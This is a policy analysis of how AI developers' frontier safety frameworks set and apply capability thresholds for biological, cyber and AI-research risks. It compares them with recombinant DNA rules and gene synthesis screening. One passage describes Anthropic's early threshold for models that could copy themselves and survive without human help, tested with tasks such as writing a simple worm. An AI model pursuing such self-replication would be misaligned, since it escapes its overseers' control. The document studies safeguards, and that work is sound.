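# AI developers' first capability-threshold determinations as precedents for red lines

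## What a capability-threshold determination is and how it could set a precedent

In a capability-threshold determination, an AI developer applies its own safety policy to a particular model and publicly announces whether the model has a dangerous ability that the policy describes. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish these policies, which are known as frontier safety frameworks. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most common approach in these frameworks is the capability threshold, a written description of an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. The abilities are mostly helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

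In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, became the first developers to release models under safeguards reserved for dangerous biological capability. Both said they had not established that their models had this capability. Governments, scientists and campaigners have been looking for red lines for AI, meaning limits on its behaviour, capability or use that nobody should ever cross. Anyone drafting such a limit has to decide where it lies, and one place to start is a decision a company has already made about a real model.

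### From a written threshold to a decision

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the science of AI risk, describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes a specific step if a model reaches a predefined threshold. Such a commitment needs a threshold, tests, a rule for interpreting the results, and a consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all four.

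OpenAI set two levels of danger in each field, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It is therefore looking for the model's uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. A model reaches Critical, the more dangerous level, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

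OpenAI then tests the model with automated evaluations, each of which has a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. They also give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI may add slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better.

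The results go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them alongside everything else known about the model. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, leaves the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decide to proceed, they share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance.

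So the company that wrote the threshold, and that wants to sell the model, also decides whether the model meets it. This would matter less if the thresholds left little room for judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes a demanding standard for risk thresholds, which combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Under that standard, several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination about a model. A threshold of "meaningful" assistance probably would not pass, because two competent teams could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the assistance was meaningful.

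A model at High needs security controls, and before OpenAI releases it, it also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### Three outcomes and two decision rules

Tests on people are small and noisy, and their results often leave a range of possibilities. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its threshold as making novices at least three times as likely to complete a difficult laboratory procedure as novices with only the internet. It recruits 40 volunteers and gives half of them the model as well as the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it.

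The measured uplift is 1.8 times (45 per cent divided by 25 per cent), which is below the threshold of three. With so few volunteers, however, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.4, so the model might not help at all or might more than quadruple the success rate. Because that range includes three, whether the developer must act depends on a rule for handling the uncertainty, which is independent of the model.

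| Where the interval lies | Outcome | "Act unless the capability is ruled out" | "Act once it is shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly at or above 3 | Crossed | New safeguards | New safeguards |
| Wholly below 3 | Not crossed | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| On both sides of 3 | Cannot rule out | New safeguards | No new safeguards |

The two rules give different results only in the bottom row, which is where this model falls. If the developer repeated the trial with 400 volunteers and saw the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 2.4, and the developer could release the model without new safeguards under either rule. Real determinations use many kinds of evidence and seldom depend on a single interval, but they share this structure.

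The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test well. A developer that must act unless it can rule a capability out has a reason to run better tests, since a good test might spare it the expense of safeguards. If it must act only once the capability is shown, it can postpone that expense by testing weakly. The objection to the more cautious first rule is that it produces false alarms. It may also become less useful for telling models apart as they improve, because fewer of them are clearly harmless and the same label ends up on models that differ greatly in danger.

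Anthropic's policy adopts the cautious rule, applying stronger protections both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's April 2025 text is closer to requiring action once a capability is shown, although the company promised to start work on safeguards when a model merely appeared likely to cross the threshold. The text's list of the group's possible next steps does not mention a model whose capability the company cannot rule out. That case arose at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers had made similar statements in 2025.

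A determination that treats a model as over the threshold on these grounds is a precautionary designation. It commits the developer to safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence about the model than a finding that the capability exists, and citing it later as proof of the capability would be a misreading.

### Safeguard triggers and red lines

Nearly all the thresholds in company frameworks are safeguard triggers, so crossing one changes the conditions under which the developer may go ahead. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows the company to deploy a model if its capabilities are far enough from the thresholds, or if they have passed a threshold and the required safeguards are in place. A red line would prohibit deployment in the second case, even with the safeguards in place.

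OpenAI's Critical level comes nearer to a prohibition. For a model at that level, the April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself controls that condition. The company also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level, so the strictest limit in the document could change before it ever applied.

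A developer can also loosen the consequence attached to a trigger for reasons unrelated to its own model. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. A red line with that clause would no longer be a red line once another developer crossed it. To make the adjustment, OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly, judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

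A legislature or a group of states could still take a company's description of a dangerous capability and forbid that capability outright, but the prohibition would be their own addition.

### Binding precedent, persuasive precedent and focal points

The word "precedent" comes from law, where it has a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes two kinds of authority a decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances surrounding it, such as who made it and on what evidence, give good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if the decision itself forms part of the law. Binding precedents have practical authority, and in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, later courts must generally follow them even when they think them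 wrong. A court that cannot overrule a precedent can avoid following it mainly by "distinguishing" it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies another result without implying that the earlier court erred.

Judges must follow binding authority whether or not they agree with it, but other material can only persuade them. Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2004) teaches students that primary sources of law are either mandatory or persuasive, and that secondary sources are only ever persuasive. *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority* (2018) points out that lawyers define nonbinding authority only by its lack of binding force.

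A company's determination cannot bind in this sense, because the company is not a court and its safety group has no power over a regulator or a rival. The determination does not bind the company either, unless a law or contract makes it binding. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a firm that orders stationery from a supplier in January. The supplier may hope for another order, but the firm has set no precedent for itself. If a statute adopted a developer's threshold, the threshold would be binding because it was in the statute.

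A determination can have persuasive force, which depends on its reasons and on how much of the evidence other people can examine. As a precedent, a precautionary designation offers almost no support for the claim that a model has the capability, because the developer did not claim to know. It may still be a good argument that a responsible developer who is unsure should apply the safeguards anyway.

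It is also unclear how widely such a decision applies. Lawyers face the same problem with court rulings. In one famous case, a manufacturer was liable to a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Later readers had to work out whether the ruling covered only drinks, all consumables, or any product that can injure people if its maker is careless. Similarly, a decision to add safeguards to a model because it might help novices with biological weapons could set a precedent for biology alone or for every capability on the developer's list.

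A decision can also guide people who find the reasons for it unconvincing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Noon works because each person expects the other to think of it, not because it is a better time to meet. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Developers and governments that want a common threshold face a similar problem, because many lines would be tolerable and agreeing on one is valuable. The first line that a company applied to a real model stands out because it was first. Negotiators could settle on a poor threshold because it is the only one everyone knows.

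### Fixing the line in advance or case by case

Whoever draws a red line can specify it precisely beforehand, or state it in general terms and let decisions about particular models settle the details. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed this choice for law in general in *Rules Versus Standards*. In his usage, a rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge applies it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work for people to interpret and for judges to apply. When people can work out more easily what a rule requires, they are also more likely to comply with it.

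If a rule takes an extra amount of work C to write and saves an amount s each time somebody applies it, it saves work overall once the number of cases exceeds C/s. Case-by-case decisions made sense when developers had one or two doubtful models to judge, but a rule makes more sense as the number grows to dozens of models from many companies.

A precise rule can also draw the line in the wrong place. A law that banned any model scoring above 80 per cent on a certain biology test would catch a model that had learned facts but was useless in a laboratory, and would miss one that gave excellent practical help the test did not measure. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when it receives that detail. In operation, the threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is mostly a standard, even though it is published in advance like a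 rule, because it has little definite content until the Safety Advisory Group applies it to a model. Early determinations therefore help settle what the threshold means, as early judgments do for a vaguely worded statute, though without an independent judge or an appeal.

The argument against letting a red line develop this way is that a standard's precise meaning is settled late, possibly only after serious harm has occurred. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk is reduced because developers are supposed to decide whether a model crosses a threshold before they release it. But the model could still be stolen, or used internally by its developer, before that decision is made.

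### How to tell whether anyone has followed a determination

A later body can borrow from a developer's determination in three ways. It can copy the wording of the threshold, rely on the finding (for instance, by treating a model as dangerous because its developer said so), or attach the same consequence by requiring comparable safeguards of others. A parliament that adopted OpenAI's description of High capability and then banned models that meet it would be copying only the wording. Each kind of borrowing needs its own evidence, and the best evidence is a document in which the later body acknowledges it.

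OpenAI's framework has two small examples in its footnotes. In one, OpenAI says its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy. In the other, it says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The note about Meta is stronger evidence of influence, since similar practices can develop independently. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was more explicit. It said its template for safety frameworks drew primarily on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on a document about the common elements of company policies.

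Similar wording without such an acknowledgement proves little, because laws also influence company policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. If a phrase appears in both a statute and a company policy, the company may have taken it from the statute, or the company and the legislators may have taken it from the same advisers.

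Requiring documentary evidence will miss some influence. French courts do not formally treat earlier decisions as law or mention them in their judgments, but lawyers routinely cite earlier cases to judges, and those cases shape the law of civil wrongs. A focal point may leave even less written evidence, because people can converge on a familiar line without arguing for it. If no document connects a later rule to a developer's decision, the influence is unproven but not ruled out.

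## Safety thresholds that scientists and industry set before governments did, 1974 to 2026

In biotechnology, scientists and companies have twice written safety thresholds that the US government later turned into public rules. In 1974 molecular biologists limited their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Within two years the government had made similar limits a condition of research funding. In 2009 companies that make DNA to order agreed on how to check their customers' orders. The government published voluntary guidance a year later but did not issue a policy with independent verification and penalties until November 2026. That policy covers only buyers who take federal research money.

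### Recombinant DNA and the NIH Guidelines

By 1973 biologists could insert a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could cause disease. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already given up a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes his shock when he learned that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment.

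Berg convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and *Science* published the group's letter in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to wait until an international conference had assessed the hazards before doing experiments that would give bacteria new drug resistance or new toxins, or put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Many scientists protested. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone still observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

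About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation helped to pay for the meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The participants replaced the moratorium with a scale that sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched each level with precautions. At low risk, for example, researchers could not pipette by mouth, only laboratory staff could enter, and procedures likely to produce aerosols needed a safety cabinet. The participants also said a few experiments should not be done, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scheme therefore consisted mostly of safeguard triggers, with a few red lines above them.

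An NIH committee used the Asilomar statement as interim rules while it wrote its own. The NIH Guidelines of June 1976 also matched precautions to risk, but they divided containment into two kinds. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, described how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria until no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

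Researchers could offset weaker physical containment with stronger biological containment, or the reverse. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, a laboratory could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 facility or EK3 bacteria in a P3 facility. The Guidelines also prohibited several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment.

Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their NIH grants. Private firms, which had no grants to lose, said they would comply voluntarily. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure that let companies submit projects for review without giving up their trade secrets.

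The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the NIH. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and in July 1976 the city council voted for a moratorium. It then appointed a board of residents, which concluded that the work could proceed. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private laboratories, which the NIH could not regulate. The ordinance also added some safeguards and banned P4 work.

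Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have done the same for the whole country, but passed none. Many scientists lobbied against the bills. By then they had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, because E. coli K-12 had proved very hard to turn into a pathogen. The NIH relaxed its Guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were either exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

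The NIH adopted the Asilomar scientists' categories, their provisional judgements about which experiments were risky, and their use of containment as the response. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting's guidelines the model for the NIH's own. The NIH mainly added penalties for breaking the rules. The risk judgements resembled what AI companies would later call precautionary, since nobody at Asilomar had shown that a recombinant organism was dangerous. They did little lasting harm to research because a standing committee could lower the containment level when better evidence arrived.

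Critics objected less to the limits than to who had set them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The participants at Asilomar had also concentrated on laboratory accidents and mostly set aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions. They did accept delays to their own experiments, but a group that restricts its own work may still leave out risks that matter more to other people. Cambridge's residents were in a better position to raise those risks.

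### Gene synthesis screening, from company codes to federal policy

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit online, and send it by post. Synthetic DNA is useful for making vaccines, but scientists had also used it to recreate poliovirus in 2002 and the Spanish influenza virus in 2005. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes how Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Washington state, began screening orders after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. Software compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens, and when it found a close match, a human expert checked the customer and the purpose. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, a newly discovered cause of haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron, which had never found a customer with malicious intent, reviewed the order, decided that it was legitimate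 and filled it.

The gene synthesis industry produced two competing codes in late 2009. A group of German firms, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), drafted one openly. Five large companies, which together held more than 80 per cent of the world market, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and wrote the other in private. The two codes were almost identical in substance, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The IGSC's protocol required members to screen every gene order and refuse any order for a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the Select Agent List, the US government's list of pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use.

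The companies disagreed mainly about who would control the standards. Blue Heron and GENEART, a large German supplier, refused to sign the IASB code because it left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. Smaller firms worried that the IGSC's members would ignore their interests when revising the protocol.

A federal advisory committee had recommended in December 2006 that the government require screening. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance because they feared that binding rules would obstruct research, disadvantage US suppliers against foreign ones, and go out of date quickly. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009 and the final guidance in October 2010. The IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* records.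 HHS revised its guidance in October 2023, extending it to RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

Worries about AI then helped turn the guidance into a requirement. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 directed agencies to make screening a condition of life-science funding, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) built on the HHS guidance. Providers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

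Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add enforcement terms (text in Ballotpedia, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The officials missed the deadline by 15 months. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) described the path forward as uncertain.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders, and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised.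 A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and one in California address this gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

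The United Kingdom issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that if the US made screening a condition of access to its market, the practice could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would want American customers. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the US share of the world synthetic biology market at roughly 40 per cent, which gives that idea some support.

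### The minimum length: 200 and 50 nucleotides

A screening rule needs to set the minimum length of order that suppliers must check. Length is measured in nucleotides, the single chemical letters of DNA or RNA, or in base pairs when the DNA has two strands. A high minimum lets someone buy a dangerous sequence in unscreened pieces, but lowering it produces more false alarms, because short stretches of DNA are more likely to occur in harmless organisms too. Each alarm costs money. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time even when software does most of the screening.

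As a test in 2006, a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA 78 nucleotides long and received it at a home address. Screening would have caught the order if the minimum length for screening had been 50 nucleotides, but not if it had been 200.

| Date | Text | Shortest order to screen | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | IGSC protocol | No minimum for gene orders | Applies to members |
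| November 2009 | Draft HHS guidance | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| October 2010 | Final HHS guidance | No minimum for double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | White House framework | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Condition of federal funding |
| November 2026 | National policy | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal funding, with verification and penalties |

The figure of 200 first appeared in the government's draft, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). A few commenters thought 200 too short to be practical and proposed 1,000. A larger group said that the limit had no scientific basis and that most providers already screened every order of double-stranded DNA. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), HHS agreed that the limit was "not scientifically justified",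 accepted the point about existing practice, and removed the minimum. This is unusually good evidence that industry practice influenced the government, because HHS cited that practice as a reason for changing its text.

HHS kept a method called Best Match instead of adopting the rest of the companies' practice. Best Match flags an order only when the closest match in a public database is a sequence from the Select Agent List. Experts at a workshop in January 2010 had criticised it as weaker than either industry code, since it would miss dangerous viruses that were not on the list, such as the SARS virus. One participant warned that if the government endorsed Best Match, companies that wanted cheap screening would adopt it and their competitors would have to follow. HHS answered that nobody yet had clear criteria for identifying dangerous sequences beyond the official lists, and it allowed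 providers to use better methods.

The 2024 screening framework set a minimum length of 200 nucleotides, a threshold HHS had rejected fourteen years earlier. A minimum made more sense by then because the framework also covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, which laboratories routinely buy in short pieces. Rutgers University told its researchers that providers should screen anything of 200 nucleotides or longer, and that the minimum would fall to 50 on 13 October 2026, exactly three years after HHS issued its revised guidance.

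The new policy keeps the figure of 50. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt objects that someone could buy many shorter fragments from different suppliers and join them. Fifty is a compromise between that risk and the cost of checking more orders, so cheaper or more accurate screening would justify a lower number.

The IGSC's members agreed in 2009 to keep their records for at least eight years, and the 2026 policy requires suppliers to do the same. The consortium chose eight years because of the time limit for bringing criminal charges. Officials may have followed the consortium, or they may have chosen the number for the same reason.

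### What made the thresholds easier to adopt

For gene synthesis, the government borrowed some of the companies' wording about which orders to screen. The companies relied on the government's judgment of what is dangerous, and the IGSC built its protocol around an official list of pathogens and toxins. The consequences changed most. The IGSC's members had to refuse certain orders, HHS only recommended checks, and later federal rules put the main penalty on researchers who buy from the wrong supplier.

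Government also influenced industry. Gammack, writing as the head of a DNA synthesis company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the IGSC based its protocol on federal guidance. However, the protocol's first version came out nearly a year before HHS finished that guidance. After so many revisions by both industry and government, crediting either with the whole standard would be misleading.

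Measurable thresholds helped in both fields. An inspector can test whether bacteria survive at a rate below one in 100 million, or send a supplier a fake order and see whether it objects. The IASB considered sending fake orders in 2009, and NIST will now test suppliers in a similar way. But publishing a threshold also lets attackers know what to stay below. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants 90 per cent of providers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests, but it also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which providers would let an order through.

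Correcting a badly placed line may make it harder to measure. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were due to start screening in October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. This test describes the danger better, but applying it takes much more judgement than comparing sequences with a database. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the new test.

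Funding gave the government leverage without a new statute. This leverage worked quickly for recombinant DNA because universities did most of the early research and depended on the NIH. For gene synthesis, a funding condition also helps companies that already screen. Gammack calls the voluntary system "largely an honor system" in which a provider that skips screening may win the order. Gronvall argued for a funding condition because it turns screening into a commercial advantage. In both fields, though, the leverage did not reach privately funded work, and Congress had not extended the rules to everyone by November 2026.

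Thresholds also lasted longer when someone was responsible for revising them. The NIH committee could relax its rules as evidence came in, and NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences under the new policy. NTI notes that a future administration could still rewrite the policy and that NIST's duties depend on its budget. The 2025 order had already shown that one president can easily undo another's framework, even when both want screening.

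Critics of industry codes have mostly worried about firms that never sign them. A *Nature* editorial on the IASB code, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that some companies would always be happy to work in an unregulated grey area and that pressure from customers was only a hope. Hopkins instead raises the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies that help write a rule shape it for their own benefit. The IGSC's private drafting gives some grounds for that concern.

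It is harder to say whether the codes delayed binding rules. Nearly twenty years passed between the advisory committee's call for compulsory screening and a federal policy with real penalties. Officials said they kept screening voluntary because of the burden on research, foreign competition and the speed of technical change, and those reasons would have existed without the codes. By 2010 the companies had also made screening normal across most of the market, before the government asked them to. The codes probably did more good than harm, but they were a poor substitute for a rule that covers every supplier.

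### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Gene synthesis is the closer of the two comparisons, because its thresholds came from companies that had products to sell and competitors who might undercut them. But those companies had a much simpler judgment to make, since a supplier can count the nucleotides in an order and compare the sequence with a list, while an AI developer has to estimate uplift from noisy tests.

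Gene synthesis companies also took their list of dangerous agents from the government, whereas AI developers decided for themselves what counted as dangerous. A supplier that refuses an order loses one sale, but an AI developer that finds its newest model over a threshold may have to delay the product on which much of its revenue depends, so it has a stronger reason to doubt the finding.

The history of recombinant DNA is reassuring partly because *E. coli* K-12 was the same organism in 1979 as in 1974, so five years of experience with it could justify weaker precautions. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and evidence that one model was safe is much weaker evidence that the next one will be. A standing committee could still revise AI thresholds, but it should not expect to relax them as the NIH did.

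Governments also have less influence over AI developers through research funding. The NIH could withdraw grants that scientists needed, but the largest AI developers are funded by private investment and sales. A government could refuse to buy models from developers that ignore a threshold, as it now tells federally funded researchers where to buy DNA. Losing those sales would matter less to a company with hundreds of millions of other customers. A threshold for AI would therefore probably need a statute sooner than either of the biological thresholds did.

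## The thresholds developers wrote before any model reached them, 2023 to April 2025

AI developers based the form of their first thresholds on biosafety rules. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, following an idea from the research organisation ARC Evals, later called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels required stricter precautions for more dangerous abilities, much as in the earlier NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA. Anthropic described its approach as "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

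Over the next 19 months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote biological thresholds and revised them. In April 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI still judged all their models to be below these thresholds, so they had chosen the wording before having to apply it to a difficult case.

### Anthropic's first definition of ASL-3

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also qualified if someone could make it that dangerous with extra training that cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

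A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for this threshold, such as writing a simple computer worm, and allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic had no comparable tasks or pass marks for biology. It planned to define the threats first, then the capabilities that would make them worse, and then the tests. It warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer".

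In October 2024, Anthropic turned its specific threshold, for self-copying, into a checkpoint because it no longer believed that those abilities called for ASL-3 protections. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and speed up Anthropic's preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic reworded the vague biological threshold but kept it as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

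To avoid overshooting a threshold during training, Anthropic also planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power needed to reach a model's capability without better training methods. The tests would raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. A model just below the alarm level at one test could then reach at most four times that level by the next, which would still be only about two-thirds of the danger level.

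That calculation works only if someone can identify the danger level. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in its October 2024 revision, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

### How OpenAI moved its levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 with four levels of risk. For CBRN weapons, a model was Medium risk if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It was High if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat. It was Critical if it could help anyone at all to create a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or do the engineering or synthesis itself. OpenAI said its estimates of where the levels lay were speculative.

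OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was High or below. In April 2025 OpenAI called repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed approach, and decided to assess each safeguard separately.

The April 2025 framework also changed the biological thresholds. High now covered only help to novices with known biological or chemical threats, so a model that enabled an expert to develop a modest new threat no longer qualified on that ground. Helping anyone create a known threat, which had been Critical in 2023, was no longer on the Critical list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.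 However, it now specified what it would compare a model with, which it had previously left vague. On balance, OpenAI had narrowed its thresholds before it had to apply High to a model in biology.

### The biological thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March, added a second CBRN threshold above the existing one. The existing threshold, now called CBRN-3, concerns people with basic technical training. The new one, CBRN-4, concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could bring a team of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

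Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The 2024 version had two biological levels, one for models that could help non-experts develop known threats and one for models that could help experts develop new ones. The revision replaced both with a single level for CBRN weapons, called "CBRN uplift 1".

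| | CBRN-3 (Anthropic, March 2025) | High (OpenAI, April 2025) | CBRN uplift 1 (Google DeepMind, February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An actor with few resources |
| How much help | "Significant", compared with online resources in 2023 | "Meaningful", compared with tools available in 2021 | "Significant", enough to raise substantially the ability to cause mass casualties |
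| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Company governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| What follows | ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before general release |

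A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

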